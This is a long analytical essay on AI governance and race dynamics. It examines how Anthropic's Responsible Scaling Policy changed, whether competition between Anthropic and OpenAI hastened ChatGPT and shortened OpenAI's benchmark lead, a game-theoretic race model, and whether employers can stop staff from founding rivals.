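When Anthropic announced the policy, it said it hoped other frontier developers would adopt the system. A company that could not build its next model until it had solved a safety problem would have a commercial reason to solve it. The policy also stated that it would not be acceptable for Anthropic to have a dangerous model just because other companies had them.

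Other companies did adopt similar policies. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind followed with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund count 11 other companies with such policies and add that the policies served as a foundation for laws in California and New York and for the EU's AI Act. Some companies have also built classifiers, programs that detect and block dangerous requests and answers, to stop their models from helping with biological weapons. The classifiers are better evidence of improved safety than the frameworks, because a company can publish a framework without changing how it builds anything.

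The commentator Mowshowitz sharply criticizes Anthropic's later changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy. But in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he credits the policy with getting OpenAI and DeepMind to develop their frameworks, and notes that the idea then entered state law.

But Anthropic did not invent responsible scaling policies. Paul Christiano and ARC Evals, the group that later became METR, were already developing them, and Anthropic thanked both for their advice. Governments also wanted companies to adopt such policies. Britain asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, and 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul the following May to publish frameworks. Some frameworks would therefore probably have appeared without Anthropic, although perhaps later and in a weaker form. By going first, Anthropic made it harder for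 other companies to argue that such a policy was impractical.

Companies can also copy each other's exceptions. In October 2024, Anthropic expanded a clause that let it relax its safeguards if a competitor went ahead without equivalent ones. OpenAI added a similar clause in April 2025. Whether or not OpenAI took the idea from Anthropic, such clauses let each company relax its safeguards if the other is careless, so their main promises protect less against a race than they appear to.

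### What Anthropic removed in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy as version 3.0 and removed its commitment to pause. Critics say this broke a promise to stop if Anthropic couldn't control the risks. That is broadly right, but the earlier promise had exceptions, and the new version kept Anthropic's existing safeguards.

The 2023 version committed Anthropic to pause or delay new models whenever "our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply with the safety procedures". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) went further and described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 has no such language. Williams and Freund trace the exceptions through all three versions:

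| Version | Anthropic's main commitment | How competitors' behaviour could change it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Pause training or delay release if safety measures fall behind | Anthropic could loosen its limits only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Not train or release models that could cause a catastrophe without adequate safeguards | Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent ones |
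| 3.0, February 2026 | Keep its ASL-3 safeguards whatever others do, and publish safety goals and risk reports | Anthropic will adopt certain stronger safeguards if others do, or if it has a clear lead |

Anthropic used to start from strict requirements and could relax them if its competitors were careless. It now starts from weaker requirements and will tighten them if competitors tighten theirs or fall far enough behind. For example, Anthropic now recommends that the whole industry adopt stronger protection against theft by foreign governments, but no longer promises to do so alone.

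Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. It had expected clear tests of when a model became dangerous, but the results were ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but passing them didn't prove that the risk was high. Stronger models were available before longer laboratory studies ended. This uncertainty made it hard to persuade other companies and governments to act, and governments had also become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. Some of the strictest safeguards might also be impossible for one company to provide. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which concluded that security against the most capable states was not currently possible.

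Williams and Freund give two further reasons. The old policy would have penalized Anthropic for admitting that a model had reached a dangerous level, since the admission would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. And if Anthropic paused alone, less responsible companies might take the lead, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research.

That last argument is hard to reconcile with the original case for founding Anthropic. The company was supposed to show that a developer could act responsibly whatever its competitors did, but it later decided that some responsible actions only make sense if competitors take them too. Anthropic could reply that it has learned which actions those are. It put the ASL-3 safeguards into effect in May 2025 without undue burden, and it has kept them. The commitments it dropped concerned more dangerous models, for which the safeguards would be much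 more burdensome or might not exist.

Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but came to view it more favourably. They prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would probably not have kept, and they value the new risk reports. But they think dropping the pledge makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and they worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. However, version 3.0 commits Anthropic to try to match any competitor that has better safeguards at a similar cost, so a race to the top could now raise Anthropic's own standards too.

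About five weeks after the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) added a statement that it remained free to pause development whenever it saw fit. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported on 30 November that the company had since paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security work could keep up. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) also reported a delay in training.

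Critics who predicted that Anthropic would never slow down without a binding promise were therefore wrong, at least for now. But a voluntary pause has less effect on competitors than a promise they believe. Competitors can plan to stop too if they know in advance when Anthropic will stop and for how long, but they have to guess if the decision depends on Anthropic's judgement at the time.

### What the founders did before they left

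The case against Anthropic often begins with work its founders did before they started the company. Several of them worked on scaling laws, which describe how predictably a model improves as its size, training data and computing power grow. Anthropic says this team also led the effort to train GPT-3. Critics in the AI safety community argue that these researchers did more than almost anyone to start the race they now warn about, and that they showed other developers how to join it by publishing the scaling laws and the GPT-3 results.

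Karen Hao reports in *Empire of AI* that some OpenAI researchers wanted to increase model size gradually, but Amodei insisted on using all 10,000 chips of a new Microsoft supercomputer for GPT-3. He argued that OpenAI should build larger models as fast as possible but delay their release, so that it had time to make them safe before less careful competitors caught up. GPT-3 then led DeepMind to put more resources into language models.

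Hao rejects the usual defence that someone else would soon have done the same. Google had invented the transformer, the design GPT-3 is based on, but its leaders refused to combine their computing power for one giant model until ChatGPT alarmed them. She also reports a Chinese researcher's view that no team in China could have raised such sums for an unproven idea. This is fairly good evidence that large language models would have arrived later without OpenAI. It doesn't show how much later they would have arrived without Amodei and his colleagues, since Ilya Sutskever also wanted to test much larger models and Altman wanted to take the biggest gamble possible.

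All this happened inside OpenAI, so it is weak evidence of the effect of founding a rival. If the group had stayed, it would presumably have kept building larger models there, and OpenAI might have moved faster with its best team intact. The history is more useful as evidence of the founders' judgement. They built GPT-3 quickly because they thought a careful group should get ahead and use the lead for safety. The lead did not last, and much of the industry followed them. The case for Anthropic relies on similar reasoning, so its founders have to explain why it should work better the second time.

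One answer is that the dissenters now decide when to release their models, which they could not do at OpenAI. In 2022 they had a chance to show what difference that control made.

### Whether Anthropic hastened ChatGPT

Anthropic trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in the spring of 2022, several months before ChatGPT came out, but chose to use it for safety research rather than release it. The company later explained that it tries to be careful about demonstrating new capabilities, and that it began to offer Claude once the gap with publicly available models had narrowed. The delay probably cost Anthropic a great deal of money, since it might have had OpenAI's success if it had launched the first popular chatbot.

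But OpenAI may have released ChatGPT early because of Anthropic. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in *Inside the Chaos at OpenAI* (The Atlantic, November 2023) that OpenAI's leaders had heard rumours that Anthropic was developing a chatbot. In November 2022, according to three people who were at the company, the leaders told staff to launch one within weeks by adding a chat interface to GPT-3.5, which OpenAI already had. ChatGPT came out on 30 November.

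In *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race*, published in The New York Times in February 2023, Kevin Roose reported that some OpenAI executives feared rival companies would release chatbots before GPT-4 was ready. His article supports the claim that competition hastened ChatGPT's launch, but it is weaker evidence that Anthropic in particular did.

OpenAI said publicly that it was releasing ChatGPT as a research preview to get users' feedback and learn about the system's strengths and weaknesses. Altman and other executives told staff that seeing how people used it would help with GPT-4. This doesn't contradict the two reports, because a company can want feedback and also want it before a competitor's launch. But the feedback would have been just as useful a few weeks later, so the wish for feedback doesn't explain the hurry.

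The effect on timing may have been small. Roose reported that OpenAI planned to release GPT-4 in early 2023 along with some chatbots, and GPT-4 came out that March. If OpenAI had kept to that plan, the public would have had a similar product about three and a half months later than it did. The delay could have been longer if the plan had slipped, or shorter if another company had launched first.

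Even a few months could have mattered, because ChatGPT changed what other companies did. Google declared an emergency, Meta put far more money into AI, and investors began to fund Chinese developers. Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) claims more broadly that the generative AI boom might not have arrived so quickly without the intense rivalry between the two companies. That fits the evidence from late 2022. The effect on the years since is harder to judge, because Google and Meta were much larger than either company and would probably have entered the race once anyone had shown that chatbots could attract millions of users.

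If Hao and Warzel's account is right, Anthropic put pressure on OpenAI without releasing anything. OpenAI knew that its former employees could build a chatbot but could not know how long they would wait to release one. Anthropic's restraint could have calmed OpenAI only if OpenAI had known about it and believed it would last. OpenAI's leaders also had personal reasons to want to beat these former employees, who had left to avoid a race.

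### Zarkesh's letter

Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024 and later led a team that built research infrastructure. He resigned in about August 2026, partly because he was no longer confident that the company's existence made the world better. He published his criticisms on his website in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026), dated 26 November, and Business Insider reported them at the start of December.

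Zarkesh believes that Anthropic selects altruistic people and that Amodei cares deeply about the world, and he does not accuse the company's leaders of bad faith. He thinks this altruism is part of the problem. If employees think their company is more likely than its competitors to do good, they have a moral reason to keep it ahead, which makes it easier to justify weakening a safety rule that would slow the company down.

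He argues that Anthropic's strategy has moved in this direction. In his account, the company was at first unsure whether to work on making models more capable at all, then aimed to stay near the frontier without speeding up progress, and later came to see pushing towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, as desirable. He also cites the removal of the pause commitment and Anthropic's reversal of a decision to stop offering some customers an arrangement under which it stored none of their data. He attributes that reversal to competitive pressure.

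Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude in 2022 fits the middle stage of this history, and its current strategy is clearly more ambitious. But Amodei denies that Anthropic is trying to build safe AI before others can build unsafe AI. He uses "race to the top" to mean showing that responsible practices are possible and using competition to spread them. He also admits a tension in this, since a leading company has more influence on others but also accelerates the field. Zarkesh would reply that if this argument justifies staying ahead, almost any decision to go faster can pass as a safety measure.

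Anthropic justifies building frontier models largely by its distrust of whoever would otherwise lead. In his letter, Zarkesh worries that this justification gives the company an incentive to keep thinking badly of its competitors, especially Altman. If Anthropic decided that OpenAI had become responsible, it would lose much of its reason for competing so hard. Zarkesh noticed the same incentive in himself. He had been proud of his work, and the more he saw other companies come to share Anthropic's concerns, the harder he found it to avoid thinking that his work had done harm.

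Zarkesh cites OpenAI's recent publication of its models' perplexity losses as evidence that competitors have changed. These losses measure how badly a model predicts text, so they show how fast a company's basic models are improving. Frontier developers normally keep them secret. OpenAI published its figures without assurance that others would follow, and Zarkesh sees this as a real offer of cooperation. He acknowledges that OpenAI may want limits based on this measure because they would suit it commercially.

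According to IT之家's *Anthropic离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Business Insider report, Zarkesh criticised Amodei for giving the disclosure only one sentence in his essay. He thinks a company can't easily lead by example once it has alienated those it wants to influence, and he urged Amodei and Altman to talk to each other more.

The argument is serious, but the letter offers less evidence for some of its larger claims. Zarkesh writes that Anthropic significantly accelerated the race by advancing the frontier, by pressing OpenAI and Google to concentrate on self-improvement, and by helping China through distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on a stronger model's answers. He doesn't estimate how much faster progress became. He had hundreds of conversations after leaving, but people at competing companies have their own reasons to blame Anthropic.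 Someone who has resigned may also find it comforting to think his old employer is harmful, and those who stay may have the opposite bias.

He also praises Anthropic's safety research, its work on regulation, and its recent decisions to delay its next large training run and move many researchers from capabilities to safety. Those decisions are evidence against the strongest version of his argument, since they put Anthropic's competitive position at risk. But they don't show whether Anthropic would accept a permanent limit that favoured OpenAI, which he doubts.

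### A model of several teams in a race

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built a simple mathematical model of such a race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI, and only the first to finish matters. Each team has an ability, c, which the model draws at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. Each then chooses its level of safety, s, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Safety slows a team down, so the winner is the team with the highest value of

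c − s

The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values a disaster at 0, its own safe victory at 1, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins as long as there is no disaster, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

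Suppose that everyone knows everyone's ability, and that the leader is ahead of its nearest rival by Δ. If the leader chooses a safety level of s, the rival can overtake it by choosing slightly less than s − Δ. The rival gets a value of about s − Δ from winning this way and (1 − e)s from letting the leader win. It will therefore hold back only if s is no more than

Δ / e

The leader chooses this level of safety, or complete safety if its lead is at least e. A longer lead therefore lets the leader be safer, as those who favor a single leader argue, but so does a less hostile rival.

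For example, a leader that is 0.6 ahead of a rival with an enmity of 0.8 can choose a safety level of 0.75, which leaves a 25% chance of disaster. If some of its staff leave and found a company that is only 0.3 behind, with the same enmity, the leader has to cut its safety level to 0.375. This raises the chance of disaster to 62.5%, even though the new company never wins.

More teams therefore usually make the race more dangerous, because the two most able teams are likely to be closer together. The exception occurs when each team knows only its own ability. A team then chooses a safety level of

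c / (1 + (n − 1)e)

up to a maximum of 1, where n is the number of teams. Each team cuts its safety as the number of competitors grows. But more able teams choose more safety, and with more teams it's more likely that at least one is very able. If ability matters much more than cutting corners, meaning that μ is large, this second effect is stronger. With an enmity of 0.5, the two formulas give these chances of disaster:

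| Maximum ability, μ | Own ability known, 2 teams | Own ability known, 5 teams | All abilities known, 2 teams | All abilities known, 5 teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 72% | 42% | 67% |
| 2 | 19% | 44% | 23% | 45% |
| 5 | 3% | 1% | 10% | 22% |

In the bottom row, going from two teams to five lowers the risk when each team knows only its own ability, but more than doubles it when they know every team's ability. Frontier developers are in between. They keep many details secret, but they test each other's released models, and staff who change jobs know roughly how far ahead their old employer is. Founders who have just left the leader know more about it than almost any other competitor would, so the case in which more teams lower the risk probably fits their company less well than one founded by outsiders.

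### How a cautious rival changes the model

At first sight, founders who care more about safety than their former employer does should make the race less dangerous. People who mainly want to avoid a disaster have less reason to care who wins, so their enmity should be low. In the example above, the leader could choose complete safety with a new company only 0.3 behind, as long as that company's enmity was 0.3 or less.

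But Anthropic's founders left because they did not trust OpenAI's leaders, and distrust has the same effect as enmity. The model assumes that every team knows how safe the leader's AI is. Suppose instead that the new company doesn't mind who wins but thinks the leader's AI is only half as safe as the leader believes. It will try to overtake unless s − Δ is at most half of s, the same condition as for a team with an enmity of 0.5. If the company is 0.3 behind, the leader has to cut its safety level to 0.6 to deter it.

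This generalizes Zarkesh's point. Altruistic founders can make a race more dangerous than selfish ones if they are suspicious enough, and dissenters who found a rival are likely to be suspicious. Most would have had no reason to leave if they had trusted the leader to be careful. If their distrust is justified, their competition might replace a reckless leader with a more careful one. If OpenAI badly underestimated the risks, it would have chosen too little safety even with a long lead and no rivals. The model leaves out this possibility because all its teams judge the risks correctly.

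The model also leaves out the race to the top. Its teams can't publish safety methods that make everyone's safety cheaper. If a unit of safety slows a team by k instead of 1, the leader can choose a safety level of

Δ / (k × e)

Suppose a new rival halves the leader's lead. If the rival's research also halves the amount of lead needed for a given level of safety, the leader can be as safe as before. If the research reduces that amount by only 10%, the leader has to be much less safe. Anthropic's classifiers are the type of contribution that reduces it, but nobody has measured by how much. The safeguards that matter most for stronger models are those that Anthropic says it may be unable to provide alone.

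Other assumptions fit AI only partly. In the model, the race happens once and the winner takes everything, whereas real developers release one system after another and can learn from accidents short of a disaster. The model therefore probably overstates the danger of present competition. It may become more accurate if AI starts to do most AI research, because one developer could then pull far ahead, leaving other companies little time to respond.

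The teams in the model also can't make agreements. In his November essay, Amodei proposed laws that would require outside evaluators at every frontier developer, set a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and control the pace of progress more generally. Such laws would weaken the link between a leader's safety and the length of its lead, because a rival couldn't legally overtake by skipping the same precautions. They would also make disclosures like OpenAI's more useful, because companies can't enforce a shared limit on progress without knowing how fast each is moving. In the model, which has no such limit, knowing everyone's ability often increases the danger, as the bottom row of the table shows.

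Perhaps the largest disagreement is over how much time safety research needs. In 2023, Anthropic set out three possibilities: existing methods would be nearly enough, safety would take a major scientific effort, or safety was essentially impossible. A company that develops better methods does the most good in the second case, where its contribution could outweigh a modest loss of time. The verdict in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also depends on how hard the problem is. Anthropic looks very good if its approaches can solve it. Otherwise, it could be the best of the available companies and still fall well short.

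The AI Futures Project is less optimistic about the time required. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he wants the US to pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international agreement. Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, though he believes an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. If Lifland is right, the months that may have been lost to competition between Anthropic and OpenAI were a small part of the time needed, but the distrust between them could do more harm by making an agreement to slow down harder to reach.

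## How much of OpenAI's lead Anthropic took

OpenAI was clearly ahead of every other developer in 2023, and by late 2026 Anthropic was about level with it. OpenAI would have lost most of its lead even without Anthropic, because Google, xAI and Meta were also close behind for much of that time. Scores and release dates suggest that competition from Anthropic reduced the lead OpenAI gained with GPT-4 by at most two and a half months, and reduced OpenAI's lead by little or nothing in 2025 and by about five months in the middle of 2026. These figures leave out any delay that the departures caused inside OpenAI, which nobody has measured.

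### Three ways a departure shortens a lead

A developer's lead is the gap between it and its nearest rival, so people who leave can shrink that lead in three ways. Their new company can become the nearest rival, their old employer can slow down without them, or their know-how can help other developers catch up.

The total loss can be smaller than the sum of these losses. Suppose a leader would reach some level in month 0 and its nearest rival would reach it in month 14, a lead of 14 months. Some of the leader's staff leave and found a company that gets there in month 12. Their departure delays the leader by three months, and know-how that spreads from them brings the old rival forward to month 13. The lead is now nine months, from month 3 to month 12. The delay shortened it by three months and the new company shortened it by two. The spread of know-how did not shorten it, because the old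 rival is no longer the nearest.

If the new company then closed, the leader would regain only one month of its lead, because the old rival is a month behind the new company. Removing a rival lengthens a lead only if that rival was the nearest, and only by the gap between it and the next one.

### The year after GPT-4

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. The first model to beat it on Epoch AI's index, which combines the results of more than 50 benchmarks into one score, was Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, with 126.9 to GPT-4's 125.8. Epoch AI dates Claude 3 Opus to 29 February 2024, 352 days after GPT-4, though Anthropic announced it a few days later.

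The first Google model to outscore GPT-4 was the May 2024 version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, which scored 127.1 and was released 427 days after GPT-4. If Anthropic had not existed and nothing else had changed, OpenAI's lead would therefore have lasted 427 days instead of 352. By this measure, Anthropic shortened it by 75 days, or about 18%.

The true figure could be lower. Google released an earlier version of Gemini 1.5 Pro on 15 February 2024, two weeks before Epoch AI's date for Claude 3 Opus, but the index has no score for it. If that version was as good as GPT-4, Google matched OpenAI before Anthropic did, and Anthropic took none of OpenAI's lead.

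In December 2023, Google announced Gemini Ultra and claimed it had passed GPT-4. Google reported a score of 90.0% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, against 86.4% for GPT-4. But Gemini Ultra had reasoned through each question up to 32 times, and it scored 83.7% when Google tested it with OpenAI's simpler method. So Google was probably a little behind GPT-4 at the end of 2023 and about level with it by the following spring, whatever Anthropic did.

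The index is also too imprecise to resolve differences of weeks. Its error range for GPT-4 is 121 to 133, which easily includes the scores of both Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

### Which rival was nearest

The same calculation works for later OpenAI models that led the index. For each model, the table shows how many days Anthropic took to match or beat its score, and how many days the first other rival took.

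| OpenAI model | First Anthropic model to match it | First other rival to match it | Lead lost to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Claude 3 Opus, 352 days | Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, 427 days | 75 days |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 38 days | Meta's Llama 3.1, 71 days | 33 days |
| o1, December 2024 | Claude Opus 4, 156 days | Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 98 days | None |
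| o3, April 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5, 222 days | xAI's Grok 4, 84 days | None |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Claude Opus 4.6, 182 days | Google's Gemini 3 Pro, 103 days | None |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.6, 56 days | Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, 70 days | 14 days |

Anthropic was OpenAI's nearest rival in 2024. It held first place for 84 days that summer with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. But Google ended OpenAI's next two spells at the top, in March and November 2025, so OpenAI would have lost first place on those dates even if Amodei and his colleagues had never left.

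Some of these results depend on tiny differences in score. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came within a point of o1 after 69 days, and if that counts as a match, Anthropic took 29 days of o1's lead. Claude models also tend to be better at long tasks with software tools than other models with the same overall score, so an average of many benchmarks may understate their ability.

Leads have become much shorter since GPT-4. By June 2026, 17 more models had taken first place on the index, typically for about seven weeks. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* points out that this reflects both how exceptional GPT-4 was and how much competition has increased. Anthropic is part of that competition, but the table suggests that leads would have shrunk to two or three months even without it.

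### Where Anthropic stood in late 2026

Anthropic became a much bigger threat to OpenAI's lead in 2026. It released Claude Fable 5 in June, and ProPakistani reported that Epoch AI had scored it one point above GPT-5.5 Pro, OpenAI's best model, on its index. No Anthropic model had led the index since Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch AI revises its scores when it adds benchmarks, and its later figures put GPT-5.5 Pro ahead by 161.3 to 161.0.

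Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, OpenAI's 0.3-point lead over Anthropic, its nearest rival, was about a week in June 2026. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 155.1, more than five months behind GPT-5.5 Pro, so without Anthropic, OpenAI's lead might have been about five months. The difference is a much larger loss than any in the table, although converting scores into time is rougher than counting days between releases.

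Another index had similar results in September. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tied for the top score, 53, in tests by the company Artificial Analysis. The best model from any other company was Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, which scored 48, one point above OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 in April, so GPT-5.6 was at most about five months old, and Meta was no more than about that far behind OpenAI.

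In November, after the release of GPT-6.2, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked OpenAI second. There was then no lead to measure on that index, and the useful measure became how far behind OpenAI was.

People preferred Anthropic even earlier. In March 2026, it had the highest rating on Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Anthropic had 1,503 points, xAI 1,495, Google 1,494 and OpenAI 1,481. Arena's ratings work like those in chess, so a 22-point lead means that voters would prefer Anthropic's answer to OpenAI's about 53% of the time. Without Anthropic, OpenAI would have moved up only from fourth place to third.

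All these measures cover only models that outsiders can test, so they leave out any that a developer has built but not released. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could find software vulnerabilities on its own, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) notes that selected partners were already using it to find and fix bugs. OpenAI led the public index at the time, but Anthropic may have had the stronger model. OpenAI may also have had unreleased models.

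### Revenue and market value

Anthropic has risen faster commercially than on capability indexes. TMTPost's *硅谷最昂贵的一场分手*, a Chinese account of the company's IPO, cites Anthropic's prospectus for revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. By the end of October, sales were running at $81 billion a year. About 11,900 customers had each spent at least $100,000 over the previous twelve months, up from about 950 a year earlier.

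Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, raising about $81 billion at $83 a share in the largest IPO ever. The shares closed that day at $97.17. Based on that close, the Associated Press, in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion and TMTPost valued it at $1.27 trillion, probably because they counted different numbers of shares.

None of this shows how far ahead or behind Anthropic's models are. Anthropic's number of large customers grew more than twelvefold in a year when OpenAI or Google usually led Epoch AI's index. Anthropic had concentrated on businesses, particularly on programming, while OpenAI had built its business on consumers using ChatGPT. Some of Anthropic's revenue would otherwise have gone to OpenAI, but some comes from uses that Anthropic did much to develop.

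Money affects future leads because it pays for computing power. According to TMTPost, Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of computing purchases and leases, half of it by the end of 2030. That is roughly ninety times what Amodei expected AGI to cost when he planned the company. A developer with commitments on that scale can stay near the frontier for years even if its latest model disappoints. The flotation also made each of the seven founders' stakes worth more than $20 billion, which shows anyone thinking of leaving a frontier developer how much they could gain.

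### Whether the departures slowed OpenAI

More than a dozen core researchers followed the Amodeis out of OpenAI, TMTPost reports. They included language model scientists, policy staff and people who ran the computing systems, enough to staff a complete research company. If losing them delayed GPT-4 by three months, their departure reduced OpenAI's lead more than competition from Claude 3 Opus did.

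The dates of OpenAI's main models are consistent with a delay. GPT-2 came out eight months after the first GPT, GPT-3 came out 15 months after that, and GPT-4 came out almost three years later. Meanwhile, other developers caught up with GPT-3, which had scored 44% on MMLU. DeepMind reported 60% for Gopher in December 2021. By the end of 2022, a version of Google's PaLM had scored 75%, higher than the 70% OpenAI later reported for GPT-3.5.

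But there are other good explanations for the wait between GPT-3 and GPT-4. Epoch AI's figures imply that OpenAI used about 68 times as much computing power to train GPT-4. That is growth of about 4.5 times a year, close to the usual rate for the industry's largest models. OpenAI said when it launched GPT-4 that it had spent two years rebuilding its training software and designing a new supercomputer with Microsoft. It finished training the model in August 2022, about seven months before releasing it to the public, and spent the following months testing it and making it safer.

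In 2021 and 2022, OpenAI also released a model that wrote computer code, two that made images, and versions of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, followed by ChatGPT.

OpenAI also had people who could take over. Altman gave particular credit for GPT-4's training to Jakub Pachocki, who had worked at OpenAI since 2017 and stayed when the others left. More than two years after the departures, GPT-4 gave OpenAI the longest lead on Epoch AI's index. This makes lasting damage unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a delay of a few months, because nobody knows when OpenAI would have finished GPT-4 with the whole team. Finding out would require OpenAI's internal plans from late 2020, or a frank account from somebody who worked on the model before and after the split.

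There is less evidence that the split helped other rivals by spreading know-how. OpenAI had already published its scaling laws and the details of GPT-3 before the founders left, so Google and DeepMind did not need to learn them from Anthropic. In 2022 DeepMind published a correction to the scaling laws, showing that developers had been training overly large models on too little text. Google invested in Anthropic in early 2023 and supplied it with computing power, but there is no public sign that this gave Google's researchers access to Anthropic's methods.

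### OpenAI without the split

Deleting Anthropic from the rankings exaggerates the company's effect on OpenAI's lead, because Anthropic's people and money would not have disappeared. Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic by the end of 2024, and without Anthropic it would probably have backed another rival or spent more on its own models. Many of Anthropic's later recruits would have worked at Google or Meta, which would then have been closer to OpenAI.

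OpenAI's lead could have been longer or shorter if Anthropic's founders had stayed. With them, OpenAI might have trained GPT-4 sooner. But they wanted a veto over releases, and if they had won it and used it, OpenAI might have released GPT-4 later, despite already having the model. A ranking based on release dates would then show a shorter lead, even though OpenAI's real lead might have been longer. Supporters of a single cautious developer want a leader that builds strong models and holds them back, so public rankings are a poor guide to whether they could have had one.

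Google would have been a strong competitor in any case. It had invented the transformer and owned DeepMind, and it had its own AI chips and enough profit to pay for both. ChatGPT's success gave it a reason to use them.

Chinese developers also limited how long any American lead could be. Epoch AI found that between 2023 and late 2025, Chinese models trailed the best American ones by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14. It also found that since January 2026, the best models that anyone can download have trailed the best closed ones by about four months on average. Chinese companies make the strongest downloadable models. Some Chinese developers have trained their models on American models' answers, so a more secretive leader might have kept them further behind.

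Even with no American rival, OpenAI would probably have led by four to seven months in 2026. That is long enough for a short pause to test a model, but much less than the extra year or two that Amodei thinks could greatly reduce the risk. The split shortened OpenAI's lead, but accommodating Anthropic's founders would not have made it long enough for OpenAI to decide alone how advanced AI arrives.

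### Google, the leader before OpenAI

Google was the strongest AI developer in the mid-2010s, but it lost that position to OpenAI. OpenAI's founders started it in December 2015 partly as a counterweight to Google, which had bought DeepMind the year before. That May, Altman had written to Musk that if people were going to develop advanced AI anyway, it would be good for somebody other than Google to do it first. The email became public during Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

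The disagreement was mainly between Google and outsiders. Neither Altman nor Musk had worked on AI there. Ilya Sutskever had, and he left to become OpenAI's research director. He later said he had turned down offers of several times the pay. He had no known quarrel with Google, and the chance to help run a new laboratory seems to explain his move better than any dispute. Amodei followed him from Google in 2016. OpenAI was therefore not a breakaway developer, although Google lost two people who later mattered a great deal to OpenAI's language models.

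The departure of the transformer's inventors is a more famous example. Eight people wrote *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, and all eight have since left Google, though Noam Shazeer came back. Their departures don't explain how Google lost its lead, because six of the eight still worked there in May 2020, when OpenAI published GPT-3. OpenAI had learned about the transformer from the paper.

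Only two of the eight are known to have left with a complaint about how Google worked. Shazeer wanted to release a chatbot, and Llion Jones, who co-founded Sakana AI in Tokyo, said that bureaucracy had made it hard to get anything done. The others mostly seem to have left for opportunities:

- Illia Polosukhin left in 2017 for a start-up that became a blockchain company.
- Aidan Gomez co-founded Cohere in 2019 to sell language models to businesses.
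- Jakob Uszkoreit founded a company that designs medicines.
- Ashish Vaswani and Niki Parmar helped found Adept, and later another AI company.
- Łukasz Kaiser joined OpenAI in 2021.

The two motives are hard to separate, because an opportunity outside a company is often one the company has been slow to pursue, as Google was with chatbots.

None of the three ways a departure can shorten a lead explains Google's loss well. OpenAI became Google's nearest rival and then overtook it, but people from outside Google did the most to found OpenAI. Google's know-how spread mainly through publication. Google was slow because its managers hesitated to spend so much on one model or to release a chatbot, and most of the people who could have built one still worked there. Kaiser was the only transformer author to go directly to OpenAI, and GPT-3 was already a year old by then.

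Google then recovered without most of them. Its models took first place on Epoch AI's index in March 2025 and again that November, when seven of the eight authors worked elsewhere.

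## Whether a leader can stop its staff from founding rivals

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI on terms that allowed them to compete, and the transformer's inventors left Google one by one. Neither company had much choice, because both have their headquarters in California, where the law protects people who quit to join or start a competitor. Employers can still discourage staff from leaving or slow down those who do, but the methods open to a private company mostly delay a rival or make it more expensive to start. A government could come much closer to preventing one, but that would leave dissenters with only worse options.

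### Non-compete clauses

A non-compete clause forbids employees from working for or starting a competitor, typically for a year or two after they leave. It is the most forceful of these terms because it covers all of a person's skills, including those from earlier jobs. A confidentiality agreement covers only the employer's secrets. Checking compliance with it is also much harder than finding out where someone works, and Marx and Fleming explain in *Non-compete Agreements* that an employer can rarely tell whether a former employee is keeping to it.

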